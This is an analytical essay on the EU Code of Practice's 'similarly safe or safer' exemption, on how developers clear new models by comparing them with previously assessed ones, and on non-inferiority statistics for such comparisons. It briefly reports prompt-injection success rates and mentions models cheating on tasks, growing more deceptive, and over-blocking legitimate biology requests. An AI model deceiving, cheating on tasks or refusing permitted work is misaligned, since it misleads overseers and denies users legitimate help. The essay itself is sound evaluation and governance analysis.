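The developer also does not have to repeat parts of the same model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Heron 2 legally counts as the same model as Heron 1, so the developer could use this rule without meeting any of the conditions in Appendix 2. It would, however, need to explain why a biology study done before the laboratory training is still appropriate. A newly pretrained model has no earlier assessments, so on a literal reading the developer could not use the rule for it.

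### What the status buys

A developer whose model is similarly safe or safer gains these exemptions:

- It does not need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk (Appendix 3.5).
- After release, it does not need to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk. This access would otherwise include the model's written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5).
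- It does not need to update the Model Report every six months, a duty that applies only to its most capable models. For this exemption, the model must have the status for every risk identified (Measure 7.6).
- It does not need to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models have the status, it does not need to publish a summary of its safety framework either (Measure 10.2).

Measure 10.2 does not specify whether a model must qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk before the developer can keep the summary private. Requiring it to qualify for every risk makes more sense, because otherwise Heron 2's persuasion scores could justify withholding information about its biological weapons risk. The Code also tells signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. The exemption is less useful to large American developers than it seems,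 because California's law requires them to publish reports anyway.

The developer must still submit a Model Report to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3, the report must justify how the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions. Measure 7.4 requires a separate explanation if no outside evaluator took part. The report must also include the safety margins, the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the case for the model's safety would no longer hold.

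The AI Office normally receives all this by the time the model goes on sale. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send a shorter report first and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The shorter report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it can leave out the detailed justification under Measure 7.3. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office saw why it had no outside evaluation.

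A newer model can also lose this status if its reference model stops qualifying. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete every part of the assessment it had skipped, and it can keep selling the newer model in the meantime. At the current pace of releases, customers may have moved on to a successor before the deadline.

The deadline does not suspend the developer's other duties. If a serious incident involving the reference model materially undermines the case for the newer model, the developer must update the newer model's report within a reasonable time. It must also restrict or withdraw a model if necessary to keep risks acceptable.

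### From derived models to similar ones

The test was narrower in the Code's third draft, of March 2025, four months before publication. Under its measure on "safely derived models", developers were to use best efforts to reuse what they had learned from an earlier model's risk analysis. For instance, they could rely on that model's test results instead of repeating the tests.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
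|---|---|---|
| Link between the models | The new model comes directly from the old one | None needed |
| History of the old model | Assessed under the Code | Assessed under the Code, or on the market before 10 July 2025 |
| Benchmarks | General capabilities | Relevant to the risk |
| Changes that rule a model out | Foreseeable gains in general capability, changes to risk-relevant abilities or tendencies, weaker safeguards | Known differences that could materially raise the risk |
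| Scope | The model's whole risk profile | One risk at a time |

Heron 2 would have failed the draft test for all four risks because its developer trained it to be more capable. It can still pass the final Code's test for manipulation. A newly pretrained Heron 3 would not have been eligible for the draft test because it would not have been derived from an earlier model.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that too broad a definition of similar models "would potentially open a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. In its comments on the draft, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face welcomed the measure because it avoided duplicated effort on derived models. The final definition is much broader than the one that prompted the warning.

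Some of the changes are improvements, though. A developer using only benchmarks of general capability could have missed that some of Kadadekar's quantised models refused less often, and benchmarks chosen for the risk give a better chance of finding such changes. Judging each risk separately also makes sense, since training on laboratory data is a poor reason to repeat a study of election propaganda. The greater danger is in no longer requiring the new model to descend from the earlier one. Two models from separate pretraining runs can have the same scores for different reasons, so the developer has less reason to assume that they are alike in ways it has not measured.

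The drafters also changed their minds about regular updates. In the third draft, they removed a requirement to re-evaluate models every six months, to avoid creating unnecessary work. The final Code requires a new report every six months for a developer's most capable models, but exempts those that are similarly safe for every risk.

### How OpenAI and METR use the clause

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites Appendix 2.2 in its section on keeping Model Reports up to date. OpenAI will decide every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model is similarly safe or safer, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed".

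OpenAI's public summary is looser than the Code in several ways. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exemption applies, while OpenAI promises only to determine whether to write one. OpenAI leaves out the requirement that the model be similarly safe for *each* identified risk. It also looks only for material changes in capability, whereas the Code's exemption requires that the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed at all. If an update made a model more deceptive but no more capable, OpenAI's wording on regular updates would not require a new report. OpenAI does list serious incidents and riskier uses as possible reasons for an update at any time. The summary also does not release OpenAI from the commitments it made by signing the Code.

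OpenAI is also vague about outside evaluators, writing that it "may" seek their input. The Code requires them unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. OpenAI's framework alone doesn't show which exemption the company would rely on if it didn't use outside evaluators.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote its example framework for developers to adapt. The August 2025 version follows Appendix 2 closely, including the July 2025 cut-off and the six-month deadline. For each risk where a model qualifies, a developer using the framework may run lighter evaluations, reduce outside evaluation and monitoring, and simplify its reporting. The developer must still assess every other risk in full, watch for unexpected abilities and behaviour, and reconsider the decision if new information emerges.

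The permission to run lighter evaluations is the most questionable part. The Code's exemptions concern outside evaluators, updates and publication, and none of them allows a developer to test its own model less thoroughly. METR may have relied on Appendix 2's reference to "reduced" parts of the assessment, which is a possible reading. The template also limits the comparison to *capability* benchmarks, while the Code requires relevant ones. For a risk like loss of control, where the model's tendencies matter as much as its abilities, a relevant benchmark might have to measure how often the model deceives or cheats.

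A developer that copies the clause is using METR's reading of the Code, but METR does not present the template as good practice. In the November 2025 version, METR wrote that it did not believe the framework reduced risks to acceptable levels or represented its recommendations where regulation did not require them.

### Who checks the claim

The developer chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, decides which differences are negligible, and judges whether its own model passes. The most serious objection to the test is that if the developer decides that its model passes, it does not have to involve the outside evaluators who might have disagreed.

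The drafters justify the arrangement on grounds of proportionality. Samwald and colleagues write that scrutiny should match the risk and that developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Qualified outside evaluators are also scarce, and having them examine a near-copy of a model they have just tested would leave them less time for models that need it more. The AI Office can review the justification and ask for more samples from the tests and for the developer's records of how it made key decisions.

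How well this works depends on whether the AI Office has time to check companies' claims. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs and vice-chairs warned that the office had few staff and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had also drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models could pass the $10^{25}$ threshold within a few years. With that many reports, the office may not give much attention to a claim that a model resembles an older one.

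Outsiders are unlikely to notice a weak claim. A developer has to tell the AI Office, but not the public, that it is relying on Appendix 2, and "similarly safe or safer" status can also excuse it from publishing a summary of the report. Companies could therefore have been using the exemption since enforcement began in August 2026 without customers or researchers knowing.

The AI Office could make the test stricter without rewriting it, by issuing guidance on what counts as a negligible difference or a relevant benchmark. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the office may clarify the Code's concepts this way and will review the whole Code at least every two years. Signatories would have to decide whether to sign any new version, and they may withdraw from the Code at any time.

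## Arguing that a weaker model is safe because a stronger one was cleared

The European test requires a separate comparison for each risk. In their 2026 system cards, developers usually make the simpler argument that a new model must be below a danger threshold because they judged a stronger model to be below it. Anthropic relied at least partly on this argument for five models released between May and October: Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

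Much of this argument is common sense. If experts have found that a large model cannot replace a rare weapons specialist, it would be odd to pay them to assess a small model that does worse at everything. But "weaker" usually means weaker overall, and such a model could still be better at a particular dangerous task.

### What the argument assumes

Suppose that the biologists have now studied Heron 2 and cleared it, and the developer wants to sell a smaller, cheaper model, Heron Mini, without another study. It needs four premises:

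1. Heron 2 really is below the threshold.
2. Heron Mini is no more capable than Heron 2 in any respect that matters for the danger.
3. The danger depends only on those capabilities, and it never falls when one of them rises.
4. The testers brought out the abilities of both models equally well.

Let $c_1, \dots, c_k$ be the relevant capabilities, such as planning laboratory work or designing a protein. Premise 3 means that the danger $D$ is some function $f(c_1, \dots, c_k)$ that never decreases when a capability increases. If $T$ is the threshold, then

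$$D_{\text{new}} = f(c^{\text{new}}) \le f(c^{\text{ref}}) = D_{\text{ref}} < T.$$

The first inequality follows from premises 2 and 3, and the last one is premise 1. The conclusion is certain if the premises are true.

Premise 4 matters because nobody observes capabilities directly. A test score $s$ is the true capability $c$ minus whatever the testers failed to bring out, $e$. The true difference between the models is therefore

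$$c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{ref}} = (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{ref}}) + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{ref}}).$$

Suppose Heron 2 scores 60 and Heron Mini scores 55, but the testers missed 2 points of Heron 2's ability and 10 points of Heron Mini's. The true figures are then 62 and 65, so the supposedly weaker model is the stronger one. Developers could easily make this mistake because they have little reason to work hard at bringing out the abilities of a model they expect to be weak.

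If premise 1 is false, the smaller model may still be safe, but the comparison gives no reason to think so. The same mistake affects every other model the developer cleared by comparison with Heron 2.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition for capability thresholds, which concern only what a model can do. It is often false for product safety. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Anthropic (2026) reports, in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, that an attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5.5 and a 7.1% chance against the much less capable Haiku 5.5, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes. Anthropic also points out that a less capable model can still pose alignment risk, which it assesses separately.

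The premises are stricter than they need to be when the reference model is far below the threshold, because Heron Mini could be somewhat better than Heron 2 at one or two things and still be safe. But a developer that claims this has to know roughly how far below the threshold that model is. Anthropic does not have much margin for novel weapons, since it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below its CB-2 threshold only "with some uncertainty".

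### Where the comparison is convincing

The argument is strongest when the weaker model is far behind at the dangerous skill itself. In a test of multi-stage cyberattacks, Opus 5.5 solved 67.6% of the challenges and Sonnet 5.5 solved 46.1%, but a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 solved only 3.3%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. Better prompts might have raised Haiku's figure, but it is hard to believe they would have raised it fourteenfold, to Sonnet's level. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 lighter cybersecurity safeguards than its other recent models, though stricter ones than Haiku 4.5 had.

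Anthropic's case for Sonnet 5 on automated AI research was also fairly strong. In June, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 was below the threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 "on every automated evaluation". That is close to what premise 2 requires, at least for the skills the tests cover.

By the autumn, Anthropic was describing Sonnet 5.5 as less capable than Opus 5.5, and Haiku 5.5 as less capable than Opus 5, on "most" of its tests instead of "every" test. This is a much weaker claim, because the remaining tests could include the ones that matter.

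### How an overall score can mislead

Anthropic also compares models with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It is Anthropic's own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, and it rests on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. In a standard form of that method, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(a_b(\theta_m - d_b)\big),$$

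where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Anthropic sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 to fix the scale.

The index gives each model a single ability score, $\theta_m$, so it rates a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at office work as fairly good overall, and the hacking skill becomes a deviation from the fit. This does little harm when skills rise and fall together, but they are less likely to when developers train a model heavily in some subjects and avoid others, as they increasingly do for safety reasons.

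Anthropic's results in the Opus 5 card include an example from ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Each model had 410 attempts.

| | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 162.1 | 161.3 |
| Virology questions with images (share correct) | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Complete attacks on ExploitBench | 99 | 132 |

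Mythos 5 has a lower index than Opus 5 but completed a third more attacks. A developer that had cleared Opus 5 first and then relied on the index would have concluded that Mythos 5 was no more dangerous. Anthropic avoided this mistake by testing hacking separately, and it ranked Mythos 5 higher.

A model can score much higher than another on one benchmark and still have a lower average. On a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a 20-point gain on one raises the average by half a point, so a loss of 0.52 points on each of the other 39 more than cancels it. Anthropic's index is not a plain average, but a single benchmark among many has limited influence on it too.

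The index is also imprecise. Anthropic estimates its uncertainty by recalculating it 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The 95% interval was 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. These intervals reflect only the choice of benchmarks, not skills that no benchmark measures or abilities that the testers failed to bring out.

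### Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview

In May 2026, Anthropic concluded overall that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model, then Claude Mythos Preview. The main doubt concerns premise 1. Mythos Preview was a large step up from earlier models, and it scored so high on many tests that they could no longer measure how far it was from being dangerous. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's risk evaluations, Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgement calls for this reason. The conclusion about Opus 4.8 depends on the same judgement calls.

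The threshold for novel weapons also changed. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it used to cover models that could significantly help people who want to develop such weapons, but by Opus 4.8 it covered only models that could functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Mowshowitz considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and objects that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification in the system card but called it a revision in its own policy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research among the policy changes.

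The inference from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8 still holds after this change, because a model below the old, lower threshold is also below the new, higher one, and so is any weaker model. But the label "below CB-2" now gives less assurance. A later model that Anthropic gives this label might still significantly help a team that already has some expertise, and a reader who compares the labels across cards would not notice the change.

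### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

In July, it was hard to decide whether Opus 5 or Mythos 5 (which has the same weights as Fable 5) was the weaker model. Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Opus 5, without experts or uplift trials, on the grounds that it did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. But Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on several of those tests.

Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on the virology questions. It also matched or exceeded Mythos 5 at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble correctly, a task that the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics built from unpublished data. A third test, also from Dyno, gives the model a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed laboratory measurement. The model has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Opus 5 had the higher median on both parts. Mythos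 5 came out slightly ahead on nearly every measure only when the models received graded reports of earlier attempts to learn from.

Anthropic nevertheless ranked Mythos 5 higher, because of what it had seen on longer tasks. In one example, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle growth, but not to the very similar GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. In one run, Opus 5 gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. It got stuck checking its own work in both runs.

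This evidence is relevant because developing a weapon would be a long project with no known answers to check against, so a model that cannot finish a day's work is less useful for it, however well it answers questions. Anthropic argues that short tests may overstate what a model can do in a real laboratory, or miss what matters there. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the ranking, writing that Opus 5 is as good as Fable 5 on many practical tasks but weaker at cyberattacks and biology, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

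Still, three runs are very few, and premise 4 is doubtful. Anthropic used an early snapshot of Opus 5 for the project, whereas for the automated tests it reported the best score from any snapshot. The model also seems to have failed more because it kept checking instead of delivering its designs than because it lacked knowledge. A user who told it to stop checking and deliver, or who split the project into shorter jobs, might have got much more out of it. Anthropic describes the experiments as a small series that it has not carried out at scale.

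Because of the ranking, Opus 5 received only the biology safeguards that Opus 4.8 had, not the broader ones on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. There was good reason to bring in experts, because the automated tests could not tell the models apart and the ranking affected which filters would apply to millions of users.

On automated AI research, Anthropic depended less on the comparison. Opus 5 was level with Mythos 5, and it beat the best human results on all but two of the company's older research tasks, so those tasks no longer showed that it was safe. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff, who had worked with Opus 5 and thought it was not close to replacing them. Internal measures also showed no sustained AI-driven doubling in the company's pace of progress. Both are evidence about Opus 5 itself, so they would support the finding even if the clearance of Mythos 5 turned out to be wrong.

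### Why Sonnet 5.5 got the safeguards of Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 six days later. The company reasoned that Opus 5.5 was below the higher thresholds for weapons and automated research, and that Sonnet 5.5 was also below them because it was not more capable than Opus 5.5. On the capability index, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12.

A gap of 1.19 points is small. The intervals that Anthropic published for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in July were each more than eight points wide, and if those for the 5.5 models are similar, the index hardly shows which one is ahead. Sonnet 5.5 also beat Anthropic's flagship on one test of programming with tools, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026).

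For automated research, this probably did not matter much at the time, because Anthropic believed it had a comfortable margin. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would reach 85%. Sonnet 5.5 could have scored a few points higher than Opus 5.5 and still been well short of that. The argument then depends on premise 1 and on whether 85% is the right figure.

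Outsiders checked that premise only in part. METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access, and Anthropic considered the findings consistent with its own. But METR (2026) described the evaluation as preliminary and wrote that it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Treating it as independent confirmation that Opus 5.5 was below the threshold, and therefore that Sonnet 5.5 was too, goes beyond what METR claimed.

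For biology, Anthropic first compared Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5 to decide whether it had reached CB-2, then with Opus 5 to choose its safeguards. It estimated that Sonnet 5.5's ability to help develop new weapons was similar to or below that of Opus 5, and well below that of Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research, which limits how far it could substitute for an expert.

Opus 5's safeguards are designed to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. Those on Opus 5.5 also restrict research that could be used for good or harm. Such filters burden legitimate scientists. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Applying the same restrictions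 to a cheaper model for everyday work would have inconvenienced many more people and, if Anthropic's estimate is right, added little safety.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) explains that the model's hacking ability was comparable to Opus 5's, so it became the first Sonnet to launch with cybersecurity safeguards like those on the company's most capable models. Anthropic was right to treat cybersecurity and biology separately. A single overall ranking would have given Sonnet 5.5 either too little protection against hacking or more protection in biology than Anthropic thought necessary.

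The biology decision is the less certain of the two. Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to known weapons, so the main reason for its lighter safeguards was its weakness in long projects, as it had been for Opus 5. Users can partly make up for this weakness by planning the project themselves and giving the model one step at a time.

### Haiku 5.5 and the RNA test

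Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the family, followed in October. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess its biology capabilities because the model was not at the frontier. On four tests related to known weapons, it roughly matched or beat Sonnet 5 but scored below Opus 5. For new weapons, Anthropic placed it above Sonnet 5, below Opus 5, and well below Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. None of those models had reached CB-2, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 had not either.

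Taken literally, premise 2 was false, because Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test, predicting the properties of sequences.

Anthropic replied that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, and that it also struggled with longer, open-ended research. This amounts to a different argument from the original one. If a project needs several abilities and each is indispensable, then the weakest of them limits the result:

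$$f(c_1, \dots, c_k) = \min(c_1, \dots, c_k).$$

On that view, better predictions do not help a model that cannot turn them into designs. In July, Anthropic had also described the RNA test as an early indicator, necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, so a high score on half of it was not meant to show that a model was dangerous.

The answer is reasonable for Haiku 5.5 working alone, but people can use several models together. Pogorelec notes that Haiku 5.5 can work as a programming assistant under Opus 5.5, and a biologist could likewise combine Haiku's predictions with a stronger model's designs. The combination might work better than either model alone. The extra danger is probably small, because researchers already have access to specialised prediction software. But testing each model separately would not reveal it, and neither would showing that each is weaker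 overall than a model Anthropic has cleared.

A surprising result is also a reason to look more closely. If a small model can unexpectedly beat Mythos 5.1 at one biological task, it may also do so at others that nobody tested. A biologist could have spent a few days checking for this, which would have been much less work than a full uplift trial.

Anthropic's rankings are approximate. It described Sonnet 5.5 as similar to or below Opus 5 in this area. It then described Haiku 5.5 as "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which would make more sense if Sonnet 5.5 were stronger than Opus 5. The descriptions could both be true, but Anthropic seems to have made broad judgements at different times rather than measured the models on a single scale.

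### Which comparisons rest on experts

The models form a chain, because Anthropic compares each one with earlier models that it had usually compared with others. For novel weapons, the links are these:

| New model | Compared with | Evidence about the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos Preview | Comparison of capabilities |
| Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 | Automated tests, two runs of a protein project; no experts |
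| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5, Opus 5 | Automated tests and expert study |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Mythos 5.1 | Automated tests and expert study |
| Sonnet 5.5 (September) | Opus 5.5, Opus 5 | Automated tests; no expert study reported |
| Haiku 5.5 (October) | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 | Automated tests only |

The two expert studies are the firmest evidence. Specialists who worked with Mythos 5.1 found that it was poor at generating new ideas and had weak strategic judgement. Three weeks later, Anthropic had another model, Opus 5.5, that "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations. Anthropic brought in experts again, though it could have simply argued that Opus 5.5 was no more dangerous. They found that Opus 5.5 also struggled to produce new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made scientific errors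 that people outside the field did not notice.

That was the right decision, and it makes the treatment of Opus 5 look worse. In July, Anthropic's automated tests also could not separate Opus 5 from the leading model, but Anthropic did not consult experts. The two cases do differ. Opus 5 had performed badly on the protein project, and a mistake about Opus 5.5 would have mattered more because it was about to become Anthropic's most capable model on general sale.

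The finding that Sonnet 5.5 is below CB-2 rests on a single comparison with Opus 5.5, which experts had examined. The decision about Sonnet 5.5's safeguards has weaker support. It depends on a comparison with Opus 5, whose own safeguards depended on a comparison with Mythos 5, and Anthropic made both comparisons without an expert study of the new model. Small errors can add up across successive comparisons. If Opus 5 was a little more dangerous than Mythos 5, Anthropic gave Opus 5 too little protection and repeated the mistake with Sonnet 5.5.

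Anthropic could shorten these chains with little extra work by comparing every new model directly with the last one that experts examined. It could also ask experts to examine the safeguards on one model from each level of protection. A study of Opus 5 would then have supported the decisions about Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as well.

### OpenAI gives a whole family the same rating

In July 2026, OpenAI gave the GPT-5.6 models Sol (the flagship), Terra (cheaper) and Luna (cheaper still) the same High ratings in cybersecurity and biology. If it had shown that Sol was below High, it could have inferred that the weaker Terra and Luna were too. But a High rating for Sol doesn't establish whether a weaker model is above or below the threshold.

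The rating is therefore partly a precaution, at least for the smallest model. With it, OpenAI does not have to prove exactly where Luna falls. If the rating is too high, users of a cheap model get some unnecessary refusals. Anthropic does something similar at its lower threshold, where it treats Haiku 5.5 as able to help make known weapons and filters it accordingly.

Models that share a rating can still have different protections. OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model, and it gave Sol and Terra classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity while it answers. OpenAI still has to judge how much weaker Luna is to decide how much protection it needs, so a family rating only postpones that comparison.

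OpenAI also ran some tests on Sol alone. It took recent ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted how often these replies broke its content rules. Those rates may not apply to the smaller models. How easily Luna can be hijacked also has to be tested on Luna itself. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic found that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The order was different in OpenAI's own test of attacks hidden in search results and tool outputs, where Terra was the most resistant at 0.946, followed by Sol at 0.910 and Luna at 0.897.

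OpenAI publishes short additions to existing system cards for specialised versions of its models. One example is the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026), which covers a model for the life sciences. It would be especially risky to argue that such a model is safe because it is less capable overall than a parent that was cleared. It could easily be worse than its parent at most things but better at biology, and an overall score would hide that.

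OpenAI did not rely on that argument for biology. The addendum lists eight biological and chemical tests, including ones on troubleshooting virology experiments, predicting how coronaviruses enter cells, and the packaging of virus shells. It gives cybersecurity and self-improvement a short section each and names no tests for them. The new testing therefore focused on the area where the new training was most likely to have changed something.

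## How to test that two models are equally safe

In July, Anthropic described the capability scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as statistically indistinguishable. The models may be alike, or the index may be too imprecise to separate them. A small or noisy enough test can't separate any two models. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, and their solution also works for AI. Evaluators first decide how large an increase in danger would matter, then show that the true increase is smaller.

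### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that two models are equivalent or that there is too little data to tell them apart. Suppose the Heron developer tests Heron 1 and Heron 2 on 100 laboratory-planning tasks each, where a higher score means more danger, and both solve 60. Luck affects which tasks a model solves, so Heron 2 could still be more dangerous. If Heron 2 would solve 70% of such tasks in the long run and Heron 1 only 60%, a comparison this small would still find no significant difference about two times in three.

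The US drug regulator's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016) describes a trial in which patients on ximelagatran, a new blood thinner, had strokes and other clots 1.39 times as often as patients on warfarin, the standard drug. The 95% confidence interval, 0.91 to 2.12, included 1, so the difference was not statistically significant. But the trial had to rule out an increase of more than about 38%, and it failed to do so because the interval extended to more than double the warfarin rate.

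Statisticians call this kind of test a non-inferiority test. The developer first sets an equivalence margin $m$, the largest increase in danger that it will count as no real difference. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the increase, and the new model passes only if the bound is below the margin:

$$\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{ref}} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{\text{new}}(1-\hat p_{\text{new}})}{n_{\text{new}}} + \frac{\hat p_{\text{ref}}(1-\hat p_{\text{ref}})}{n_{\text{ref}}}} < m.$$

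Here $\hat p$ is the share of tasks that each model solved and $n$ is the number of tasks. The figure 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, meaning that if the developer repeated the test many times, the bound would fall below the true increase only about 5% of the time. For the two Heron models, the sum is

$$0 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.114.$$

The equal scores are therefore still consistent with a rise of about 11 points. If the margin is 5 points, Heron 2 fails, but only because the test was too small to rule out a rise of more than 5 points.

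With more data, the same formula can give a firm answer. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 completed 99 of 410 attacks and Mythos 5 completed 132. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on Opus 5's completion rate minus Mythos 5's is −2.9 percentage points, so Opus 5 passes even with a margin of zero.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how much harm people are willing to accept. In one of the FDA's examples, older trials had shown that streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, prevented 2.6 deaths per 100 heart attack patients, or at least 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The FDA decided that a new drug, reteplase, could lose no more than half of the cautious estimate, so the margin was 1.05 deaths per 100 patients, and reteplase met it.

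The FDA's guidance covers effectiveness and explicitly excludes safety, but an AI developer could similarly base its margin on the distance between the reference model and the danger threshold. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a research test where Anthropic thinks 85% would be worrying, a gap of 29 points. If 85% is the right threshold, a margin of half that gap would be defensible for a successor. If the reference model were just below the threshold, the margin would have to be much narrower.

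For bad behaviour, the developer can work out the margin from the expected damage. If Heron's customers run a million long programming jobs a month, a rise of one percentage point in the cheating rate means 10,000 more jobs with faulty code each month. The starting rate matters too. A rise of 2 points is small for a model that solves 60% of a set of tasks, but it would take Heron 1's cheating rate from 3% to 5%, an increase of two-thirds.

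The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the method to side effects as well, with a margin based on the acceptable increase in risk. The agency strongly discourages companies from setting or changing a margin after a trial, because they would struggle to prove that the results did not influence their choice. It also rejects margins that a company picks to keep its trial affordable. If no feasible trial can rule out a difference that matters, the company should admit that it cannot prove its claim.

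AI developers rarely seem to set a numerical margin before claiming that two models are equivalent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none stated a margin in advance. The audit did not cover the system cards of frontier models, so some of those may state one. Anthropic's comment that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 gives no amount, and the EU's Code of Practice lets the developer decide how large a "negligible" error can be.

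Some researchers set a margin within which safety scores count as equivalent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether a model's safety scores change with its scaffold, the software that organises its work. It used a margin of 2 points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence within that margin. One scaffold, ReAct, had a statistically significant overall difference from the baseline but was still equivalent within 2 points, because a large test can detect differences too small to matter.

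A developer without a defensible margin can publish the tightest margin that its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, so that readers can judge whether it is tight enough. The developer should not then adopt that figure as its margin and announce that the model has passed. An ordinary equivalence test assumes a margin fixed in advance, although *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods meant to remain valid when the margin depends on the data.

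### How many tasks it takes

Once the developer has a margin, it can plan the size of the test. If the models are truly equal and each solves a share $p$ of the tasks, the number of tasks needed for each model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

The figure 0.842 gives the new model an 80% chance of passing (80% power). With $p = 0.6$ and a margin of 5 points, the test requires about 1,190 tasks per model. Halving the margin quadruples that number. Drug regulators usually apply a stricter standard, allowing a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a drug that is worse by the full margin, which would require about 1,510 tasks per model at the 5-point margin.

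The calculation assumes that the new model is exactly as dangerous as the earlier one. If Heron 2 is really 2 points more dangerous, it needs about 3,300 tasks for the same chance of passing. If it is 2 points less dangerous, it needs about 610. A developer therefore has to run more tasks to clear a slightly worse model, which is a reasonable incentive to make new models safer.

Running both models on the same tasks is cheaper. Some tasks are hard for every model, and in a paired comparison like this, that source of chance variation largely cancels out. What matters is the share of tasks $d$ that one model solves and the other does not:

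$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times d}{m^2}.$$

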